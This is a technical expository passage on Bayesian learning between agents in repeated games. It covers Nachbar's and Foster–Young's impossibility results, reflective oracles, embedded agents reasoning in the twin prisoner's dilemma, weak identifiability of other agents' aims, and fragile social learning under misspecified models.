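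The proof for matching pennies starts with any deterministic strategy s for the matcher. An opposing strategy, which Nachbar later called the "evil twin" of s, always shows the side s does not. The matcher loses a dollar every round against it, but would lose nothing on average by tossing a coin. If the matcher could learn to predict the evil twin under its prior, it would eventually see that s was a mistake and stop using it. So s can be a best response only if the prior makes the evil twin impossible to learn. But the evil twin is s with its output swapped, so a neutral class that contains s for one player contains the twin for the other. So if everything in the class is learnable, no deterministic strategy in it is a best response.

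Randomising doesn't help, because if a randomising strategy is a best response, then so is every deterministic strategy that always picks one of the actions it might have picked. A neutral class contains at least one of those deterministic strategies, and that case was ruled out above. The 2003 paper also replaces neutrality with a weaker condition and extends the result to players who both randomise and settle for a nearly optimal strategy. A designer therefore can't avoid the problem just by building agents that tolerate small losses.

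The theorem also implies that if players consider only opponents below some limit on complexity, their own best responses will exceed that limit. For example, if each player considers only opponents who look back three rounds, those rounds contain six choices, so the opponent needs six bits of memory and can face 64 different records. To learn which strategy it faces, a player may have to remember the opponent's response to each of the 64, which makes the player too complicated for its opponent's prior. Allowing longer memories makes the best responses more complicated along with the hypotheses, so the best responses still exceed the limit. Nachbar credits the statistician Philip Dawid with a similar observation from 1985. Roughly, if a Bayesian considers a sufficiently varied set of processes possible, its own forecasting method will be more complicated than any of them.

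### When the payoffs are slightly uncertain

Nachbar's argument concerns which strategies a prior covers. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) instead changes the game, and makes no assumptions about the players' priors, or even that they are Bayesian. In its version of matching pennies, the players win ice cream, milk shakes, Coke or crisps from each other, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize.

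Suppose A is the matcher, and B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds. A expects tails in round 11, so it plans to show tails. If B predicts well, it will foresee this and show heads, making A's forecast wrong. Any forecast that leads a player to choose one side for certain has the same problem. For both to predict well, at least one has to randomise, and the other has to know the approximate probabilities.

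A perfectly rational player randomises only when both sides have exactly the same expected value. If B thinks that A will show heads with a probability of 0.127, for example, B's tastes must satisfy this equation:

0.127 u(buy A a cone) + 0.873 u(get crisps) = 0.127 u(get a coke) + 0.873 u(buy A a shake)

Here u is the value that B gives to each outcome. In the model, these values are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game starts. B's forecast depends only on its initial beliefs and the play so far. After ten rounds there are 4^10, or about a million, possible histories, so there are at most about a million forecasts B could have made at that point. The probability that the randomly drawn values satisfy the equation for any of those forecasts is zero. The same is true in every round, so in each round at least one of the players is predicting badly.

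This argument covers players who care only about the current round. James Jordan used it in 1993 to show that such players can't learn to play an equilibrium that involves randomising. The argument is harder to extend to patient players, because they might settle into a predictable pattern of conditional behaviour without randomising. Foster and Young show that accurate forecasts would limit both players to payoffs close to zero. If either player then became predictable, the other could exploit this to win more. Accurate prediction would therefore force both to randomise for many rounds in a row. As before, the payoffs that would make them willing to do so have probability zero.

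Their theorem applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the available actions. Each payoff includes a sufficiently small random amount, and each player learns only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, may have any degree of patience short of valuing all rounds equally, and learn only from observed actions. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to equilibrium. Occasional errors don't count as failure, because the theorem concerns the average squared error over the whole game.

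The proof depends on perfect rationality and perfectly precise payoffs. A player that ignored payoff differences of less than a cent could randomise over a small range of forecasts, and the proof would no longer work. Real machines also store payoffs with limited precision, so exact ties are possible, if rare. The theorem is therefore better evidence about ideal reasoners than about machines that approximate them. Nachbar's theorem is harder to avoid this way because it also covers nearly optimal play.

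### Why one AIXI cannot expect another

AIXI's class contains every computable environment, but it leaves out opponents that are Bayes-optimal with a prior this broad, because they aren't computable. To see why, suppose a program could play the matcher's side optimally, with positive prior weight on every computable opponent. For simplicity, assume it cares only about the current round and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Somebody could then write an opponent that runs this program on the history so far and shows the opposite side.

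That opponent is a program, so it has positive prior weight c, and by the limit on mistakes from the first section, the matcher can lose at most log₂(1/c) rounds. But this opponent wins every round, so no program can play optimally under such a prior. Nachbar's 1997 paper has a related result for programs that can also toss coins, provided that the players care little about the future. For AIXI, Leike's result in the second section is stronger.

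This is why, as noted in the second section, AIXI's class of computable environments contains no other AIXI. If two AIXI agents met, each would give zero weight to the other's true policy. A larger computer would not help, because the class excludes agents like AIXI itself.

This removes the guarantee that they would learn to predict each other, but they still might. Kalai and Lehrer's condition concerns the course of play. If both agents defected in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, each would see only defections, which a very short program predicts. The missing hypothesis would matter only if one agent did something that no program in the other's class predicted well.

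### What the theorems leave open

Nachbar claims only that caution in choosing a prior cannot rule out failure, not that failure is certain or even likely. Some pairs of priors do work, such as when both players expect an equilibrium from the start, but then we would need to explain how separately built agents came to have priors that fit together so well. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is always the better action within a single round.

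The theorem also concerns both players at once, so it allows one player to have a grain of truth about a simpler one. A superintelligence could therefore learn to predict ordinary software, or perhaps people, without contradiction, but the difficulty arises when it meets agents as capable as itself.

Failing to predict an opponent doesn't always put a player at a disadvantage. In matching pennies played for money, a player that tosses a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent, even one that knows its program, as long as the opponent cannot see the coin. Players can guarantee themselves a minimum payoff in other games too, but it may be much less than they could get by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, always defecting guarantees a player at least 1 per round, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

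Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players only need to be able to learn the strategies in a class that are optimal to play. Under this weaker requirement, Norman finds that Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road every morning and both want to keep to the same side. A driver who always did the opposite of what the other expected would crash too, so a prior that leaves out this behaviour loses little. But in matching pennies, a well-informed opponent would do the opposite of what the other player expects. As in the earlier point about Go, the difficulty is greatest where the players' interests conflict.

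Foster and Young's players also learn about each other only by observing each other's actions. Agents that could prove to each other what they wanted would not have to rely on observation alone, and Foster and Young see no tension in the ordinary game with known money payoffs, where both players know the single equilibrium. Such proofs would not remove Nachbar's obstacle, which arises even when everybody knows the payoffs.

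A large class of strategies could still contain its own best responses if it didn't meet one of Nachbar's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues use an idealised device called a reflective oracle to drop the condition that every randomising strategy have a deterministic counterpart in the class.

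## Priors constructed to contain other Bayesian agents

Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other never finish. An idealised device called a reflective oracle would let each program find out what the other would probably do without running it. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, and researchers have since used them to construct priors that give positive weight to Bayesian agents as powerful as the one holding the prior.

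### How a reflective oracle works

Given a program, an input and a threshold p, the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability greater than p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. By contrast, a halting oracle can determine whether any ordinary program eventually stops, but it can't do this for programs that consult it.

The oracle's answers must be consistent with their own effects. If the program, given the oracle's answers, outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle must answer yes. If the probability is below p, the oracle must answer no. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

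Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below one half, 1 − r would be above one half, and the oracle would always have to answer yes, making r equal to 1. If r were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, making r equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. The program's probability of outputting 1 then equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer at random. Leike and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle must answer this query in this way. With a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning gives a 30% chance of a yes.

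Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever without any output. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle treats this program as if it output 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, in effect dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Different oracles may divide it differently.

A player can use the oracle to estimate any program's probabilities by repeated halving. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to a range about one thousandth wide. This avoids the regress because the player never has to run the other program.

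The original proof that reflective oracles exist showed that there must be some consistent set of answers, but did not construct one. Leike and colleagues later constructed one and proved that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers leave out too much information.

### How the oracle supplies a grain of truth

The class of all strategies that a program can carry out using one particular reflective oracle includes every ordinary computable strategy. To give Bayesian players a grain of truth about each other, the class must also include a suitable mixture of its own members and the best responses to that mixture.

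Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy ζ that plays the part of the mixture. For every strategy π in the class, there is a constant c above zero such that, for every sequence of actions h:

ζ(h) ≥ c · π(h)

Here ζ(h) and π(h) are the probabilities that the two strategies give to h, given the player's observations along the way. This property is called dominance. A player that uses ζ to forecast an opponent always gives the opponent's actions at least a fraction c of their true probability, so the usual limits on prediction errors apply.

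The difficulty is keeping ζ inside the class. An ordinary weighted average works if the weights add up to 1 and a program can compute them to any precision. The universal prior's weights meet neither condition, since they add up to less than 1 and a program can only approach them from below. Wyeth and colleagues therefore write a program that obtains its own source code and queries the oracle about its own forecasts for the earlier part of the history. It computes its next forecast from these, and the oracle fills in any missing probability.

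Best responses raise a different problem. A player can compute the values of two actions to more and more decimal places, but if they are exactly equal it will never find out which to choose. With the oracle, it doesn't need to. Let V be the value of an action on a scale from 0 to 1. In matching pennies, the player considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)

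and asks whether this is greater than one half. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the player shows heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. The best response is therefore a program that uses the oracle, and it belongs to the class.

The same device also finds equilibria. Suppose both players in a single round of matching pennies know each other's programs. The matcher wants to show heads if the opponent is more likely to show heads, while the opponent wants to show heads if the matcher is more likely to show tails. If the matcher were certain to show heads, the opponent would show tails, and the matcher would then prefer tails. The only consistent answers make each player show heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium.

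The class avoids Nachbar's impossibility theorem because some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart in it. For example, one strategy uses a numbered list of all programs that can consult the oracle. In round n, it asks the oracle what the nth program would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class must be on the list, so it is certain to differ from this strategy in the round that matches its number. The contrary strategy is on the list too, and in the round that matches its own number it has to act at random, like the program that tries to contradict the oracle.

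Foster and Young's theorem still holds, but it covers games with randomly adjusted payoffs, which with probability 1 no program can compute. Wyeth and colleagues consider only games with computable payoffs. They argue that in these games the oracle can produce the exact ties that make players willing to randomise, because the way it handles programs that never stop slightly adjusts the players' forecasts.

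### What the players learn

In the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied, players who forecast each opponent with ζ and use the oracle to choose a best response meet the conditions for convergence. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing heads with probability about one half in each round, although nobody told them to randomise. Leike and colleagues claimed a similar result in 2016 without a full proof, and thought that each player had to know the others were Bayesian, which the later proof doesn't require.

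A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players in a game of matching pennies who don't know the rules, or even that there is another player. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the opponent always shows heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. Either player could win every round by changing its routine, the matcher to always showing heads or the opponent to repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a dogmatic prior of the kind described in the first section, under which any departure from its routine probably means zero reward forever. Each routine earns enough reward that neither player ever tests this belief.

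Thompson sampling can break such a deadlock. The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis until only a small share of the total discounted reward remains, then draws again. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and the share is 5%, a period lasts 29 steps. The share shrinks over time, so the periods grow longer. Eventually a player with a dogmatic prior draws a hypothesis under which departing from the routine is harmless, departs from it, and learns whether that is true.

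If every player uses Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the oracle can compute, each player's probability of playing within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable game, including games that never repeat. The players' prior weights must add up to 1 and be computable to any precision, so the universal prior's weights don't qualify. A designer could instead give the nth program on a list a weight of 2^(−n).

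Exploration can still ruin a player without violating the guarantee, as with BayesExp in the second section. The players also learn little about situations that never arise, so they may be wrong about what would happen if somebody carried out a threat.

### Approximating and sharing the oracle

A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to it, even if no one can tell how close the latest guess is. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, and that strategies achieving the convergence result for unknown games are limit-computable too.

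Their method builds the oracle by trial and error. At stage k, it has a table of answers to the first k queries on a list, where each answer is a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). The method runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks the table against the results. If the table passes, the method adds another query and halves the spacing between allowed probabilities. If no extension of the table passes, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

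Leike and colleagues don't say how much computation the method needs, but a simple count suggests how fast it could grow. When the method moves from ten queries to eleven, each old answer can stay the same or move up or down by one new, smaller step, and the eleventh answer has 2,049 possible values. That makes up to 3^10 × 2,049, or about 121 million, tables to check. The search might succeed on the first table, but it might also have to discard that table later. Ten queries are only enough to estimate one probability to about one part in a thousand.

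Stopping the search early loses the general guarantee, because an agent that uses an unfinished table is an ordinary program, and a more powerful opponent could run it and work out the best reply. Tossing a hidden coin would still protect the agent in matching pennies, but not in games where a good strategy needs accurate forecasts. More computing power would improve the approximation, but the opponent might also have more.

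The players also need to use the same oracle. Consistency doesn't determine every answer, so there are many reflective oracles. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, one oracle might have both keep left while another has both keep right. A driver with the first oracle would crash into a driver with the second. They might learn from a harmless collision, since "always keep right" is a computable strategy that each considers possible, but the general theorems no longer apply. Even two developers who used Leike and colleagues' method could get different oracles if they tried the candidate tables in different orders.

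Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It might also be reasonable for copies of one AI model, if they all ran the same approximation. For AIs built in secret by separate groups, the assumption would beg the question, because it would give them a shared way to settle their expectations before they interacted.

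### A prior over universes that include the agent

In the constructions so far, a player's hypotheses describe everything except its own policy. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations, so in each round the agent updates first on the action it takes and then on what it observes.

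Joint AIXI, described in the second section, also predicts its own actions, but its own behaviour lies outside its hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses this by extending reflective oracles to whole universes. It also proves that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. A universe in the class can therefore contain agents that use this predictor.

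Ensuring that the prior contains a grain of truth is harder when the universe it describes includes the agent. Ordinarily, a designer can change an agent's prior without changing the environment it is supposed to cover. Here the true universe includes the agent, whose actions depend on its prior. If the designer adds a missing universe to the prior, the agent may act differently, which may make the true universe one that the prior still omits.

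An agent can avoid a great deal of planning by predicting its own actions. It can choose the action that looks best assuming it will then act as its self-model predicts. At first this gives it only one step of planning. But the self-model gradually learns to predict these improved choices, so planning one step with it then has the effect of planning two, and so on. Under further assumptions, the agent ends up acting like one that plans indefinitely far ahead.

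This kind of prior also lets an agent learn about others from itself. If it thinks another AI came from the same base model, it can predict what that AI will do in an unfamiliar situation by considering what it would do itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that an agent whose prior allows for such similarities predicts at least as well, on average, as one that has the same beliefs about itself and about its environment but treats the two as independent. An agent that overestimates how similar others are to it could still predict badly, because the average is taken over the agent's own prior.

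### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an AI agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and has conclusive proof that its opponent is an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the copy does, the agent gets one point more by defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But copies that reason identically will make the same choice, and both do better if they both cooperate.

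Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause. It recommends defecting, because the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect if it learned it had taken that action. It recommends cooperating, because an agent that cooperates should expect its copy to cooperate too. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reason evidentially.

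An agent can reason this way even when it isn't sure it faces a copy. Let α be its probability that the opponent is a copy, and suppose the opponent's strategy is otherwise an independent draw from the same prior. The probability that the opponent cooperates is then higher by α if the agent cooperates than if it defects. The agent gains two points if the opponent cooperates, whatever the agent does, and loses one point by cooperating itself. It therefore cooperates if 2α > 1, or α > 1/2.

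The paper then considers two such agents who play repeatedly but care only about the current round. They are identical, though neither knows this at the start. Each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies, because unrelated strategies would often differ. Suppose that 5% of the prior weight on strategies belongs to those that defect for as long as the opponent does, and that each round of mutual defection eliminates half of the remaining weight. The probability of facing a copy then rises as follows.

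| Rounds of mutual defection | Agents that start at 10% | Agents that start at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4% |
| 1 | 17% | 7% |
| 2 | 28% | 13% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 28% |
| Without limit | (they now cooperate) | approaches 45% |

The agents that start at 10% cooperate from the fifth round on. Those that start at 4% defect forever, although they are also copies and see the same evidence for the first four rounds. Further defection cannot raise their probability to one half, because an unrelated strategy that always defects would look the same.

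Both outcomes are what the paper calls subjective embedded equilibria. Each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own model, including whatever its choices imply about the others, and nothing that happens contradicts the model. The paper proves that, in repeated games where everybody sees every action, embedded agents that choose a best response in this sense converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. The result requires their priors to contain the true universe and to give positive probability to every history and action, since an agent can't work out what an action would imply if it considers the action impossible. If an agent's prior treats its own policy as unrelated to everybody else's, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's, and play approaches an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

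A subjective embedded equilibrium doesn't require the agents to be right about actions they never take. Suppose two unrelated agents each start out 60% sure that the other is a copy. Both cooperate in the first round, which makes each more confident that the other is a copy. They might cooperate forever, each believing that if it defected, the other would too. This mistaken belief benefits both agents, but against an opponent that always defects, either one would cooperate once, get a payoff of 0 instead of 1, and learn that it wasn't facing a copy.

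### How much weight simplicity gives to a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that a preference for simplicity favours a large α. A universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity, because one description covers both. The paper also proves that under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

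This shows that α should not be zero, but it supports a large α less than the comparison of lengths suggests. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the instruction to add another just like it takes 10. A universe with a copy has 2^990 times the weight of a universe with any particular different agent of 1,000 bits. But there could be as many as 2^1,000 different agents of that length, so together they could outweigh the copy by about a thousand to one. By this rough count, α would be about one in a thousand, however complicated the agent was.

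Even an α this small could be enough for cooperation in the repeated game. The agents end up cooperating if the prior odds of a copy exceed the total prior weight of strategies that always defect in reply to defection. But "always defect" is a very short program, and if it takes fewer bits than the instruction to add a copy, the agents will never cooperate. Which is shorter depends on the programming language, so a difference of one or two bits could determine whether the agents cooperate.

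Real systems might have much better evidence than this. An AI that knew its opponent ran on the same model, with similar instructions, could reasonably start with a high α. It would still have to assess whether the two would reason alike in this game. If their instructions told them to represent different clients, for example, they might interpret the situation differently and reach different decisions.

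### Treating a choice as evidence

Many philosophers reject evidential reasoning because it can favor an action that is evidence of a good outcome but doesn't help cause it. Suppose a robot believes that developers usually install careless robots in safe buildings and careful ones in dangerous buildings, and it is deciding whether to inspect the wiring. Skipping the inspection would be evidence that it is careless, and therefore that the building is safe. An evidential reasoner might skip the inspection for this reason, although this does nothing to make the wiring safer. The robot's prior links its policy to its environment in the same way as the prior of an agent that thinks it may be facing a copy of itself.

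Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that if a robot already knows how careless it is, it will learn little more from its decision about the inspection, so the decision should not change its view of the building. This works if the robot knows itself well, but the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* start out uncertain about their own policies and learn about them partly by acting, so the reply may not help them early on.

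The paper gives two reasons for the evidential approach. It makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it suits current AI models, which estimate the probability of what comes next given what came before and can't easily separate causes from correlations. Someone who thinks defecting against a copy is rational won't accept the first reason, because it assumes cooperation is the right result. The second is a reason to expect some AI systems to reason evidentially, whether or not they should. But developers could change this by training a model with rewards. A model trained against opponents whose choices had no connection with its own would get more reward by defecting, and it might keep defecting against a copy.

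## Mistaken and conflicting beliefs about other agents

An agent can learn to predict what another agent does without learning why. This is enough while the situation stays the same. But if a single large deal follows a long series of small ones, predicting what the other agent will do depends on knowing its aims, and its past behaviour may fit several aims equally well.

### Behaviour that fits more than one aim

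A model is unidentifiable if some rival model gives the same probabilities to everything the agent could observe. Updating by Bayes' rule then leaves the odds between the two at their prior value, however much data comes in. Identifiability is weak if the models' predictions differ so little that no realistic amount of data would separate them.

In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), Jesse Clifton uses the ultimatum game to illustrate the problem. A proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money. They split the pot that way if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. A responder who cared only about the money at stake would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. They may dislike unfair treatment, or they may want a reputation for refusing bad offers because they expect the proposer or an onlooker to deal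 with them again.

Clifton's responder regards offers below 40% of the pot as unfair. Accepting one brings a psychological loss F, and rejecting one brings an expected future gain I, both measured as fractions of the pot. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if it exceeds F + I. If both players know that they will never meet again and that nobody is watching, I is zero, and the responder accepts an unfair offer only if it exceeds F.

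| Model of the responder | F | I | Lowest offer it accepts in ordinary play | Lowest offer it accepts in a known one-off game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes unfairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | just over 0.20 | just over 0.15 |
| Wants a reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | just over 0.20 | just over 0.05 |

Watching more ordinary games does not change how much weight a proposer gives each of the two models of the responder. Suppose the proposer now meets the responder in a known one-off game. If it gives the models equal weight, it offers just over 0.15 and keeps about 0.85. If it gives the reputation model 90%, an offer just over 0.05 has an expected value of about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is slightly better. But if the responder actually dislikes unfairness, it will reject that offer and both will get nothing.

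Clifton acknowledges choosing this prior to produce a bad outcome, and it only just does, since a proposer at 89% would make the safe offer. The proposer could also tell the models apart by watching a single game known to be one-off, with an offer of 0.10. However, a responder that wants a reputation has a reason to avoid such a test, because it benefits from looking like one that hates unfairness. Clifton gives such deliberate concealment as one reason identifiability is worse among strategic agents. Another is that each agent may have to model how the others model it, which adds models that could fit the same data.

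Clifton suggests two remedies, choosing priors about other agents carefully and building agents that can reason over many models that fit equally well. The second remedy would not have helped this proposer, which already averaged over both models correctly.

### Aims and errors of planning

Both of Clifton's responders plan well. The problem gets harder if the other agent might also make mistakes, because what looks like a preference could then be a mistake. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. They model behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what an agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions.

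An AI that has declined every trade a rival offered might dislike trading and plan perfectly. It might also love trading but always choose the worst action for getting what it wants, or it might want nothing and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations fit its behaviour, and similar explanations exist for any behaviour.

They are also short. If the AI's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, an explanation on which the AI plans perfectly and is rewarded for exactly that behaviour needs those 1,000 bits plus perhaps 30 more. The true account of the AI's aims and errors implies the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than 1,000 bits, and it could be far longer because it has to describe how the AI goes wrong. A simplicity prior can therefore favour the true account by only about 30 bits, and may strongly favour the false one. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also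 takes only a few extra bits, so the prior barely distinguishes an agent from one with the opposite aims and a planner that produces the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring an agent's aims from its behaviour requires assumptions that cannot be learned from behaviour. An agent facing a superintelligence might assume that the superintelligence plans well, which would rule out the perverse planner. But that assumption would not rule out either of Clifton's two responders, or a perfect planner that wants to do whatever it did. The result covers only inference from behaviour, so an agent that could read and interpret the superintelligence's code or training records might infer its aims better.

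### When everyone learns from everyone else

Agents also learn about the world from other agents' behaviour, and small mistakes about those agents can make what they learn surprisingly inaccurate. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) models a very large population in which everyone gets one private hint about an unknown quantity, such as the quality of a product. In each period, everyone chooses between two actions, such as recommending the product or not, and then sees the choice of one randomly selected person. Choices depend on tastes as well as beliefs about quality. People update by Bayes' rule and never observe their own payoffs.

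If agents know how tastes vary in the population, nearly all of them eventually learn the true quality. But Frick and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about tastes can prevent this. For any true distribution of tastes and any level of quality, there is a mistaken distribution as close to the true one as you like. If agents believe that distribution, nearly all of them eventually become certain of that level, whatever the real quality.

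A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this happens. Suppose a product's quality runs from 0 to 1, and the share of honest consumers who recommend it equals the quality they believe it has. A company secretly pays 2% of consumers to recommend the product, but everyone thinks the figure is 1%. Consumers initially believe, correctly, that the quality is 0.3.

The actual share of recommendations is 2% plus 30% of the remaining 98%, or 31.4%. Someone who thinks that only 1% are paid will therefore estimate the product's quality at about 0.307. Once honest consumers believe that, more of them recommend the product, which seems to justify an even higher estimate. If everyone sees the whole population's choices in each round and revises their estimate to fit the latest round, the estimate changes as follows.

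| Rounds | Believed quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 0.97 |

If consumers believe that the quality is q, the actual share of recommendations is 0.02 + 0.98q and the share they expect is 0.01 + 0.99q. These are equal only when q = 1. The true quality appears in neither expression, so it doesn't affect where beliefs end up. Frick and colleagues describe the learning as "decoupled" from the truth. Once everyone is certain that the product is perfect, they observe what they expect and have no reason to look for a mistake.

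A consumer who learned alone would be much safer. Suppose this consumer also thinks that 1% of shoppers are paid, but watches shoppers who have each tested the product and ignore one another. The share of recommendations stays at 31.4%, so the consumer settles on an estimate of 0.307. This is what Berk's theorem would lead us to expect, since the closest hypothesis is nearly right and the consumer's beliefs do not affect the data.

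People who underestimate how much tastes vary can all settle on the same middling belief whatever the truth is, while overestimating the variation tends to push beliefs towards the extremes. Frick and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth distributions, any mistake, however small, divides the possible truths into a finite number of ranges, with a single final belief for each range.

A less detailed hypothesis class would protect the consumers. If they considered only qualities in steps of 0.1, they would stay at 0.3, because neither neighbouring value fits the recommendations better. With steps of 0.01 they would drift to 0.51, and with steps of 0.001 to about 0.95. Frick and colleagues prove in general that learning from a finite list of possibilities still works if the agent's mistake is small enough, but the largest tolerable mistake shrinks towards zero as the list becomes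 finer. As in the regression experiment of the fourth section, adding hypotheses can make an agent's conclusions worse.

The table uses a shortcut from Frick and colleagues' explanation of their proof. In the full model, people give equal weight to everything they have seen, so the drift keeps slowing. By a rough calculation for this example, halving the remaining distance to 1 would take 2^99 times as many rounds, which is effectively never. If the company paid 20% of consumers and people thought it was 10%, halving the distance would take 512 times as many. So the theorem about arbitrarily small mistakes describes what happens over unlimited time, and a population with a very small mistake could stay nearly right for any practical length of time. The danger is greater for agents that discount old observations, and agents in a changing world have good reason to do so, as the fourth section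 explained.

### When learning is robust

Fresh evidence about the world can stop the drift. Suppose one honest consumer in ten tests the product and recommends it according to its true quality. The others don't know who these people are, and still think 1% of consumers are paid. Beliefs then settle at about 0.36. They settle at about 0.65 if only one honest consumer in 100 tests the product, and about 0.94 if only one in 1,000 does.

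This helps to explain why *Learning With Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) finds, more reassuringly, that learning is robust to small errors in a general model that includes several kinds of mistake about other people. Frick and colleagues attribute the difference to Bohren and Hauser's assumption that new public evidence keeps arriving, or that some people act only on their own information. Frick and colleagues add that if the public evidence is weak enough, the outcome can still be nearly as bad as with none.

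It can also help if some people know the true distribution of tastes and exactly how many others are mistaken about it. These people learn the truth, and their behaviour keeps everyone else approximately right as long as the others' mistake is small. But if the better-informed people are even slightly wrong about how many others are mistaken, the original failure can return and affect them too.

Some mistakes about others are useful. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) mentions a result by Arieli and colleagues that people who slightly underrate the quality of others' information may do better, because the expected number of them who choose wrongly is finite.

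Regular evidence is not always enough, however. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, study two partners who see the output of a joint project in every period. Each partner i chooses how much to shirk, x_i, and the output is:

y = a − θ(x₁ + x₂) + noise

Here a is the team's capability and θ is the unknown harm done by shirking. The true value of θ is 0.8, and both partners know it is between 0.7 and 0.9. Given their payoffs, each partner does best to shirk by 1 minus its estimate of θ. One partner slightly overrates the team's capability. In the simplest version, each also assumes the other shares all its beliefs.

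Their beliefs then move apart. In this example, the tiny error about capability has already brought partner 1's estimate of θ to 0.79 and partner 2's to 0.81, and its further effect is ignored. They shirk by 0.21 and 0.19, so the project loses 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 on average. Partner 1 thinks that partner 2 also shirked by 0.21, so it divides the loss by 0.42 instead of 0.40 and gets a θ of about 0.76. Partner 2 divides by 0.38 and gets about 0.84. Each then changes how much it shirks, which makes the other's assumption about it even less accurate.

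With probability 1, one partner ends up certain of 0.7 and the other of 0.9. Beliefs close to the truth would be a possible resting point, which economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium (reviewed in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo, 2026). But the partners have zero probability of settling there, because random noise eventually pushes them away. So an analyst who checked only that a good equilibrium existed would wrongly expect the partners to reach it.

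The partners would learn approximately correctly if they had the same small bias about capability. According to a companion paper, *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability*, a small bias does little harm in a similar game if it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. Murooka and Yamamoto also note that the partners, unlike the consumers, would keep being surprised by the output and might eventually question their assumptions. In the August 2026 revision, Murooka and Yamamoto claim the failure only for a certain class of games.

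The partners could also explain to each other how they interpret the evidence. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models a network of people who share both their beliefs and their views about what each hypothesis predicts. The group settles on one interpretation, which depends mainly on its most influential members, and then becomes certain of whichever hypothesis best fits everyone's data under that interpretation. If accurate interpreters have the most influence, they can save the group from error, but influential people with a bad interpretation can lead it to reject a truth it would otherwise have found. The people in this model aren't full Bayesians. They revise their interpretations only by talking to each other, so the data can never correct a mistaken one.

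### The common prior assumption

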